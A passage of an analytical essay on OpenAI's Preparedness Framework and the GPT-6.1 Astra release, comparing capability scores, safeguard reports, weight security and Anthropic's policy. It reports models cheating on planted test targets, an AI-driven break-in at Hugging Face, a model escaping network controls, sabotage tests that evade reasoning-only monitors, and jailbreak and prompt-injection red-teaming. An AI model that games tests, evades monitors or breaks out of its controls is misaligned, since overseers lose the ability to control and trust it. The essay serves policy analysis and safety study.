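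A second test measures how the model responds to a persistent attacker, who converses with it and changes strategy in response to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The results don't depend on assuming that attempts are independent, because the testers actually make the repeated attempts.

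### From a score to two reports

In 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. It says this arrangement parallels one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

To prepare a Safeguards Report, staff first list the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards that would address it. They then choose a method for measuring how well each safeguard works and an efficacy threshold it has to meet. The report contains this mapping, the evidence on each safeguard, any important limitations and an assessment of the residual risk.

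In the published summary of Astra's report, OpenAI focuses on two cybersecurity risks, that a malicious user might use Astra to attack well-defended critical systems and that Astra itself might take an unauthorised harmful action. The company examined scenarios including disruption of industrial control systems and a major intrusion into international finance. For each, it asked how much Astra would reduce the expertise, time and money an attacker needed, which is a far more direct question than whether the safeguarded model passes a hacking test.

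The summary also includes limitations that test scores would not show. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can automatically pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. It cannot do so for some API requests, because nothing links them into one conversation. It does not run this monitoring in one older interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI adds that harm could occur before the monitor intervenes.

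After the Safety Advisory Group judges the residual risk, it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

That judgement applies to a particular release under particular conditions. If OpenAI later allowed customers to fine-tune the model, or published its weights, the old reports might no longer apply and the company would have to assess the model again.

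### Evidence for each claim

OpenAI's framework describes three claims a Safeguards Report can make about malicious users, and a report may rely on different claims for different routes to harm.

**Robustness** means that users cannot draw out the dangerous capability because the model refuses and withstands attempts to get around its refusals (jailbreaks). The most useful evidence is red-teaming that records what resources the testers used and whether they succeeded. If skilled testers need months and a lot of computing power to find a jailbreak, a safeguard may be adequate against an amateur but not against a state. OpenAI also accepts results from jailbreak bounties and benchmarks, and records of how common jailbreaks were in earlier releases. AI Lab Watch doubts that those records help much in judging the risk of one sophisticated team repeatedly jailbreaking a new model. They are better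 evidence when severe harm would require many separate teams to succeed.

**Usage monitoring** means that the developer will catch a user who gets harmful help from the model before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Testers need to know the monitor's recall (the share of harmful conversations it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). They also need to know how quickly staff respond, how long the developer takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

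A simple calculation shows why the number of accounts matters. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 8.5% of attempts, and each failure carries a one-in-five chance of a permanent ban. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2) ≈ 32%

The attacker's chance of succeeding on that account never rises above 32%, however long they keep trying. Without the bans, that chance would approach 100%. But an attacker who can open five accounts has about an 85% chance of succeeding on at least one of them. The ban rate here is invented, but a developer with real figures for detection and account creation could do the same calculation.

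Monitoring also works better against some threats than others. OpenAI is less worried about its safeguards missing a single harmful answer about biology, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need tailored help with many steps, which would give the company time to notice a pattern. In cybersecurity, one working exploit may be enough, so banning the user the next day could be too late.

**Trust-based access** is the claim that the people who can use the capability will not use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI's possible safeguards include identity checks, established relationships with customers, and limits on what each group can do. As evidence, OpenAI suggests a gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse. This is the hardest of the claims to test in advance. Vetted users may behave well for months before someone steals an account. OpenAI includes this risk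 in Astra's threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue.

Each claim calls for a different measurement, and a capability test on the safeguarded model provides at most a small part of the evidence for the first. The test can show that the model refuses the standard questions, but not how much effort or money a jailbreak takes, how quickly the developer bans a user, or whether a customer is honest.

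### Harm without a malicious user

The 2023 post-mitigation score was of little use for assessing the other route in Astra's report, harm that the model causes on its own initiative. A model might refuse every dangerous request and still break into a system to help it finish an ordinary task.

Evidence about this route comes from giving a model an opportunity to misbehave and observing what it does. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment. Attacking that target would amount to cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI had not built training exercises to imitate this test, though it had penalised cheating in other tasks.

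AI Lab Watch argues that tests of this kind cannot provide strong evidence of safety if a model is trying to deceive its testers, because it could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely afterwards. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that a rate of zero on two planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

A developer can therefore try to show that it would catch a misbehaving model, whatever the model's intentions. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage simulated versions of its own services while completing a genuine coding task, and to hide the sabotage. Astra often evaded monitors that could read only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could also see its actions. Against the production system, it sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert, which pages the security team. These results show which part of the safeguard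 needs work.

### Outside tests of Astra's safeguards

OpenAI also reports several tests of Astra's safeguards by other organisations. SecureBio used a set of biological requests called BioTIER, and decided beforehand which ones a model should refuse. The safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of those, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3%, down from 99%.

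OpenAI's own results look much better. Astra's average safety score on OpenAI's severe biology prompts was 0.998 out of 1. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because SecureBio chose its own requests and decided for itself what help was acceptable. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse vary substantially in risk. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on a refusal rate when the developer supplied the prompts and marked the answers. BioTIER shows which requests the safeguards stop, but not how much work it would take to get past them.

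Four private organisations tried to get past Astra's safeguards. They used a special testing interface that told them at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request, which is more than an ordinary user would learn. OpenAI judged the severity of any jailbreak by how much prohibited behaviour it unlocked, and then by how much ability the model retained afterwards. For cybersecurity, testers measured retained ability with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. This is a sound way to use a capability test on a safeguarded model, because testers run it after they have got past the safeguards. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

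OpenAI gives no hours or budget for their work, so the result doesn't show how much effort a successful attack would take. For its internal testing, the company estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing power that ran the model under attack. That search had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders don't see. Some of OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. Previously known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits. Together, the results suggest that jailbreaking Astra takes substantial resources, but not that it is impossible.

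Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, measured a different danger. Its attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page, to make the agent harm its user. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks to estimate the average chance that at least one would succeed within 15 attempts. The figure was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure includes the number of attempts, which a refusal rate alone does not.

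### What "sufficiently minimize" commits OpenAI to

Some reports about the 2025 change did not distinguish capability from residual risk. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. But the old limit applied only to the post-mitigation score.

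The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the change makes no functional difference for High models, because both versions rely on safeguards to remove the danger. But he calls the new text a large retreat, and doubts that layers of ordinary safeguards will hold against a model well above the High threshold. He thinks they mostly delay the problem. He also points out that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and revise the framework, so the document does not bind the company to anything.

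AI Lab Watch's objection that OpenAI sets no level of assurance would apply even if the company followed its framework faithfully. AI Lab Watch observes that the duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would suit any level of dangerous capability, so it doesn't define the standard for High. The capability threshold is also vague. OpenAI's High level in biology covers models that enable novices to create known threats, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that means one novice in 10,000 or all of them. Two honest reviewers could agree on all the evidence in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether it passed.

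OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Mowshowitz welcomes the duty to announce the change, but warns that a company could easily use the clause as an excuse when the competitor's model is much less capable.

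OpenAI said in 2025 that the update strengthened the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The update did add a list of claims and the kinds of evidence that could support them. A defender of the framework could argue that a single required number would give false precision. The ten-attempt figure for Astra falls from 59% to 25% if one untested assumption is changed, and to 8% with a different assumption about a classifier. A rule that the figure must stay below 10% would give developers a reason to choose the convenient assumption. Even xAI's simple ceiling on how often a model answers restricted requests depends on who writes the requests.

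This reply is a persuasive argument against a single number for the whole system, but a much weaker one against numbers for individual safeguards, because OpenAI's own procedure already calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. The company publishes indicative thresholds for its capability tests but no equivalent for its safeguards. For example, the system card gives Astra's safety score on the severe biology prompts as 0.998, but doesn't give the score that would have been too low for release.

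## Why capability without safeguards sets the security requirement

Safeguards against misuse are designed mainly for people who use a model through its developer. Someone who steals the model's weights doesn't go through the developer, so the quality of those safeguards doesn't indicate how well the weights must be protected. Since 2023, OpenAI has based its security requirements for model weights on what the model can do without safeguards, citing the risk of theft.

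### The theft argument

OpenAI gave the argument in a single clause of its 2023 framework. It promised security designed to stop anyone getting round its mitigations by exfiltration, which means copying data out of a protected system. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans.
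2. The thief can remove the refusal training that the copy retains.
3. So the harm a stolen model makes possible depends on what it can do without safeguards, which is what the pre-mitigation score measures.
4. A developer should protect weights in proportion to the harm that their theft would make possible.
5. So the pre-mitigation score should determine how well the developer protects the weights.

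The security requirement applies whether or not a model is released. A developer may keep a model for its own staff, with no release to approve and perhaps no post-mitigation score, but the weights would be just as useful to a thief. The requirement also applies to a model still in training, because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, because classifiers, monitors and account systems run on the developer's computers and are not part of the weights. The effects of filtering the training data carry over to the copy, but a model that really lacks some knowledge already has a lower pre-mitigation score.

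A thief may also be able to choose which version of a model to steal. One who took the helpful-only version of Astra would have no refusals to remove. Testing a model without safeguards can therefore create the file that most needs guarding, and security that covered only the public version would not protect it. An intruder on the company's network might not need a copy if they could send requests to an unreleased model from inside. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this by limiting such access to authorised staff, capping the rate of requests and monitoring them.

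The best evidence for step 2 is the gpt-oss study, in which further training removed nearly all of a less capable model's refusals. Doing the same to a model like Astra might cost much more. But a thief could also leave the refusals in place and look for a jailbreak. They could retry a refused request for as long as they can pay for the electricity to run the model, without the risk of a ban that a customer would face.

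### Computing power, skill and open models

Stolen weights are useless without computers to run them and the skill to use them, which is the usual objection to step 3. But running a model may cost little compared with stealing it. Astra's attack on a browser took 29 hours with up to 64 subagents. If a thief rented servers at $50 an hour and each server could run ten agents at once, repeating the attack would take at most about 190 server-hours and cost less than $10,000. The $50 price is invented, and the real cost could be ten times higher. Still, a group with the means to steal closely guarded weights probably wouldn't be deterred by a cost of $100,000.

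The skill needed to steal a model is a more serious obstacle, at least in biology. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, who don't break into well-defended companies. An intelligence service might, but it has little need of a model that helps beginners make known pathogens. The danger is that the thief then sells the weights or posts them online, so that novices get the model too, along with every later improvement in prompting and tools. The model would in effect become open-weight without the developer's consent. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a criminal gang or state agency that stole a model could use its capability the same day.

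Stealing a model also gains a thief little if an equally capable one is free to download. Let C be the thief's best score with the stolen model, as before, and let O be their best score with an open-weight one. The theft then adds C − O to their score. If C is 70% and O is 65%, the theft adds only five points, so strong security would protect very little.

This is a good objection, and it implies that a developer could relax its security for a model once open models catch up. But the objection is weakest when a model first reaches a threshold, since a frontier developer's newest model is usually ahead of anything free to download. O is also as hard to measure as C. A developer that tests its own model thoroughly and an open rival casually will underestimate O, while one that wants to save money on security has a reason to overestimate it.

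OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a version of this idea in its clause on rivals that release High or Critical models without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI relaxes its own requirements in response, it must still be more protective than the rival. When the rival has published its weights, that condition requires almost no security, because any protection of OpenAI's weights would exceed the rival's. OpenAI must also announce the change, but that doesn't protect the weights either. Any real limit on how far OpenAI could lower its security would have to come from the remaining condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

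Step 4 needs some arithmetic. Let q be the chance that someone steals the weights over some period, and H the harm that would follow. The expected harm is q × H. If a developer will accept an expected harm of at most T, then

q ≤ T ÷ H

A model whose theft could do ten times as much harm must therefore be a tenth as likely to be stolen. In practice, its defences must improve by more than tenfold, because a more capable model also attracts more skilled thieves. Suppose a company's defences allowed a 1% chance of theft last year, when mainly criminals were interested, and the same defences allow a 5% chance now that a state agency is interested too. If the potential harm has also grown tenfold, the company must cut the chance of theft from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold reduction.

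The argument shows that the security requirement should rise with the pre-mitigation score and that a good refusal rate is no reason to lower it. It can't show how much security is enough, because the formula doesn't supply T. Security is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter controls on research computers. A developer facing such expense and delays has an incentive to find that its model falls just short of a threshold. Even an honest finding of this kind may be wrong, because a measured score is only a lower bound on the true one.

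### The asset protection rule of 2023

OpenAI's first security rule, "asset protection", required the company to have hardened security in place by the time a model reached a high pre-mitigation level. Under the framework, this "might" include limiting access to weights and algorithmic secrets to a short list of named people through a strict approval process, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving information security a higher priority. The framework left the security team to choose and assess the measures.

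OpenAI also expected the likely thieves to change with the capability. Its persuasion example named foreign disinformation groups, but for a model heading for the critical level in cybersecurity, it planned to guard against theft by "all newly relevant actors". Matching security to the likely thieves fits the argument better than a fixed list of measures would, since q depends on who is trying to steal the model.

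The model itself might also copy its weights out of OpenAI's systems. Being able to do this under the security then in place was one way to reach the critical level for autonomy, so the same model could stop meeting that part of the definition if OpenAI improved its security. The sample tests checked whether the model could break through the defences around its weights and whether it could persuade an employee to copy them somewhere new.

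### What each category triggers under the 2025 framework

In 2025, OpenAI replaced the single security rule with requirements for each category of capability. All three categories require security controls at High, but their other requirements differ.

| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse before external release | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use |
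|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

AI self-improvement is the clearest case of a capability threshold that does not limit release. A model reaches High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI is concerned that research may begin to speed up, and that it needs to make progress on security and safety before a model reaches Critical. Refusals wouldn't help much with that, because the people doing the research are mostly OpenAI's own staff. But a thief would get a research assistant that could speed up a rival's work without any of OpenAI's precautions.

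Elsewhere in the same document, however, OpenAI states that any system reaching High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before release, with no exception for self-improvement. The specific table entry is probably the better guide to OpenAI's intent, since it lists only security controls. Astra did not reach High in self-improvement, so its release did not settle which rule applies.

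For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have misuse safeguards in place by release, because members of the public can misuse a hosted model in either area. The security controls apply earlier, while OpenAI is still developing the model.

Cybersecurity is the only area in which a High rating also requires safeguards for large-scale use inside OpenAI. A model that is good at breaking into systems might get past the software that confines and monitors it, and OpenAI would then lose its means of controlling other risks as well. AI Lab Watch pointed out in 2025 that no other threshold triggers these safeguards, and was worried about where OpenAI had set this one. A model just below High in cybersecurity would not need them, however capable it was in other areas.

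If a model reaches Critical capability in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For biological and chemical capabilities, it must also contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Protections must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and must work against outside attackers, malicious employees and the model itself.

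### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The requirement for internal use led to a dispute almost as soon as it applied. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics claimed that the company had not put the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI replied that the extra protections apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

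The phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the requirements has no such condition. OpenAI can fairly say that the risk column explains the requirements. If the danger is a model that evades its controls and then acts alone for days, a model that can't act alone for that long doesn't pose that danger.

The framework, though, lists several claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The first is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is tests of long-range autonomy. On this reading, a lack of autonomy would be a way to satisfy the requirement rather than a reason to skip it, and OpenAI could have done so by putting its autonomy results in a Safeguards Report and having the Safety Advisory Group review them. The critics' reading of the text is therefore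 stronger, even if GPT-5.3-Codex was as limited as OpenAI said.

By July, OpenAI's defence had become harder to use. That month, an OpenAI model was behind a break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not rely on the same exemption for Astra. In September, it treated unauthorised actions by the model as a route to severe harm in its own right and said this route applied to internal development as well as release.

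### Security practices and the attackers they should stop

OpenAI's framework requires several security practices for a High model. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication on managed devices, and may access only the systems they need for their job. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. The company must encrypt data, separate its networks, keep staff on call around the clock, hire outside auditors and have people try to break in. It aligns the programme with established standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

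The list includes "comprehensive" models of the threats from outsiders and insiders, but OpenAI doesn't publish those models or name an attacker that a High model's weights should be safe from. By contrast, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sets out five security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the most capable attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

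| RAND security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Two companies could follow every practice on OpenAI's list and still be at different RAND levels. Both might encrypt their weights, but one might let hundreds of employees use the decryption key while the other allows only five. A criminal who tricks one employee into handing over a password might succeed at the first company and fail at the second. The theft argument depends on the chance that a particular thief succeeds, so assessing it requires this kind of information.

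A list of practices is easier to audit. Auditors can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but they can't stage a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service. A claim to have reached level 5 would rest largely on expert judgement, since a failed break-in by a hired team would show only that this team had failed. The most useful commitment would name the attacker first and then the practices that the company expects to stop them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have tiered security requirements.

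In its main safety announcements about Astra in August and September 2026, OpenAI described stronger protection for the weights but did not say which attackers it should stop. This omission matters more for Astra than for earlier models because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems is an obvious target for state agencies. That threat would point to level 4 or 5.

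### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. It had concluded the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights, isolated test environments, and tighter limits on the networks and tools the model could reach. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

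OpenAI said on 18 August that some of the restrictions had begun in July, straight after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each affected workload to decide which could safely resume. By mid-August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

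Work involving Astra now had to meet the strictest requirements. Code the model wrote had to run in stronger sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can access. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload would not be enough to reach the internet. Some Astra training and testing already met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads remained paused. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took.

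OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

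On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, describes two further internal measures: OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, and staff may use a model of this kind only after an alignment evaluation, which can block its use.

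Encrypting checkpoints is the most direct response to the theft argument, because a stolen file is useless without the key. But the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypting stored copies doesn't protect against an intruder who reaches a machine while the model is running. Most of the other measures are meant to stop the model from escaping rather than to prevent theft. They still depend on what Astra can do without safeguards, because a model that can attack a well-defended system can also attack the system that contains it.

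### Whether OpenAI kept to its rule on Critical models

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had no Critical model and expected to update the document before it got one. It had not done so when it announced its doubts about Astra almost 16 months later, and the framework's detailed list of security practices still covered only High models. OpenAI had not promised an update, but one would have put the Critical standard in writing before the company had a valuable model waiting for approval.

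The duty to halt development is harder to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) read the framework as a commitment to pause at Critical so that OpenAI could work out further protections. The article also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, but the company's post that day said only that the model "may" have reached that level. The difference doesn't help OpenAI much, because its framework calls for extra protection even when the company only forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

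OpenAI did not mention a duty to halt in its announcements between 7 August and 3 September. It described pauses, but mostly connected them with Hugging Face or new security requirements. In Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026), a spokesperson said that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company had then taken extra time over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, that it had delayed parts of development and release while it built those safeguards, and that it believed Astra's safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk.

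The case for OpenAI is that it followed the rule by applying it to each workload separately. It set stricter controls, stopped the work that didn't meet them, and let each workload resume once it did. Halting everything, including the tests needed to find out how dangerous Astra was, would have made the model harder to secure. The 2023 framework explicitly allowed work that improved safety to continue during a halt, and OpenAI surely didn't intend the 2025 version to forbid it.

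But the 2025 wording is "halt further development", with no exception for training under improved controls. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, and some Astra training was continuing. The company may have had a complete internal standard by then, but it has not published one under the name Critical. OpenAI visibly spent time and money on security, and it seems to have respected the purpose of the rule. Outsiders can't tell whether it also followed the wording, because they can't see what standard Astra had to meet.

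Some critics thought OpenAI had passed the threshold even earlier. In July, before the company had commented on Astra's rating, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that a model involved in the Hugging Face incident looked "awfully like" it met the definition of Critical. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers but did not answer the specific questions. In August it said its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

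Johnson thought a plain reading favoured the critics, but conceded that the definition was vague. It requires exploits "of all severity levels", and he suggested that this might mean flaws that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, which the July break-in might not have involved. OpenAI's evidence on Astra did include an exploit of this kind, in which the model combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. The stricter reading would explain why OpenAI rated the two models differently, but the company had not stated it beforehand.

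The duty to halt is also voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, describes its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as Critical, but it does not tell OpenAI to stop development at that tier. Development may continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. When OpenAI published the document in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. The halt is one of those practices, so a company that wanted to drop it would mainly have to answer to the public. In February, Anthropic had already rolled back its own commitment to pause training.

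### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and would change the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, the company still assessed and released Astra under the 2025 version.

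OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is the nearest thing to a replacement. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now makes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and trains frontier models with no live internet access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model got round its network controls on 20 September, and that the company can now cut off a research workload within 35 seconds.

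These protections during development are stronger than those in the 2025 framework, and they apply whether or not a model is ever released to the public. But they are described as OpenAI's practice, without new thresholds or duties. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a rewritten Preparedness Framework or a Critical standard for security.

RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry at the end of November. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Like OpenAI's 2023 security rule, this would require developers to forecast capabilities, because a developer that waits for a test result learns about the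 threshold only after its model has crossed it. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra when the model already existed, and much of the work on securing it came afterwards.

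## How other developers separate capability from safeguards

OpenAI rates a model's capabilities and judges its safeguards separately. Other developers divide the two differently. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI cover most of the range of approaches. Those four frameworks differ in which version of the model the developer measures against a threshold, what the developer must do if the model crosses it, and whether good safeguards can lower the rating.

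### Anthropic's paired standards

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, reaching certain capability thresholds required protections at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consisted of two standards. The ASL-3 Security Standard covered theft of the model's weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard covered misuse by users.

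A threshold could require both standards or only one. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons needed both. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed the Security Standard and a written case about the risks of misalignment, but no extra protection against misuse by customers. OpenAI's self-improvement category also calls for security controls alone.

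Anthropic's deployment and security standards overlap little, as the plans on its policy page show (Anthropic, 2026). For deployment, it planned access controls, classifiers that act during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. For security, it planned to require several people to approve access to the model weights, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder.

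The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required testers to assume that jailbreaks and weight theft were possible, and therefore to test models without safety mechanisms, such as refusal training, that might hide a dangerous ability. Safeguards could not lower the resulting rating. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required standards were in place. In the second case, Anthropic also had to check that the model didn't need even stronger protection.

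### Claude Opus 4 and the insider exemption

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under both ASL-3 standards, which it had never applied to a model before. Unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level up, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra 15 months later, when it tightened security before confirming the Critical rating.

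Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the Security Standard, which already exempted the company from having to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons threat it had in mind involves many people with access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to create that situation, and added that few employees would be able to steal the model.

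The weakest-link argument is reasonable, since extra security against theft adds little protection if customers can easily get past the safeguards. But a developer can fix a jailbreak, whereas it cannot recall leaked weights. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a universal jailbreak that stays open for two weeks, and a 1% chance that an insider leaks weights that remain dangerous for two years. The jailbreak adds an expected 0.4 weeks of unguarded access and the leak adds about one week, although the leak is twenty times less likely. These figures are invented, but they show why a comparison should include how long each failure lasts as well as how likely it is. The argument for the exemption also weakens as classifiers improve, because theft then becomes the easier route.

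### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since revised it several times, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections. For each threshold, the policy now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

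The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe.

Anthropic's security recommendation for the industry differs considerably from its own plan. For a model that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons, the industry recommendation would probably mean security at around RAND's level 4, which is designed to protect against leading state agencies. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Finding that a model had crossed this threshold would therefore not, by itself, oblige Anthropic to reach level 4.

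Anthropic also gave up its general commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate protections. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs.

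Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't keep. But GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

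Anthropic can still choose to delay a model when no threshold in its policy requires it, and it did so in December 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. It built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is roughly what the theft argument recommends, since the security would be in place before there were any weights to steal.

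The current policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its protections and explains whether the benefits justify it. Capability findings and residual risk are therefore still separate. The policy no longer includes an explicit instruction to test a model without its safety mechanisms, although Anthropic still uses helpful-only versions in some tests.

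### CB-1 and CB-2

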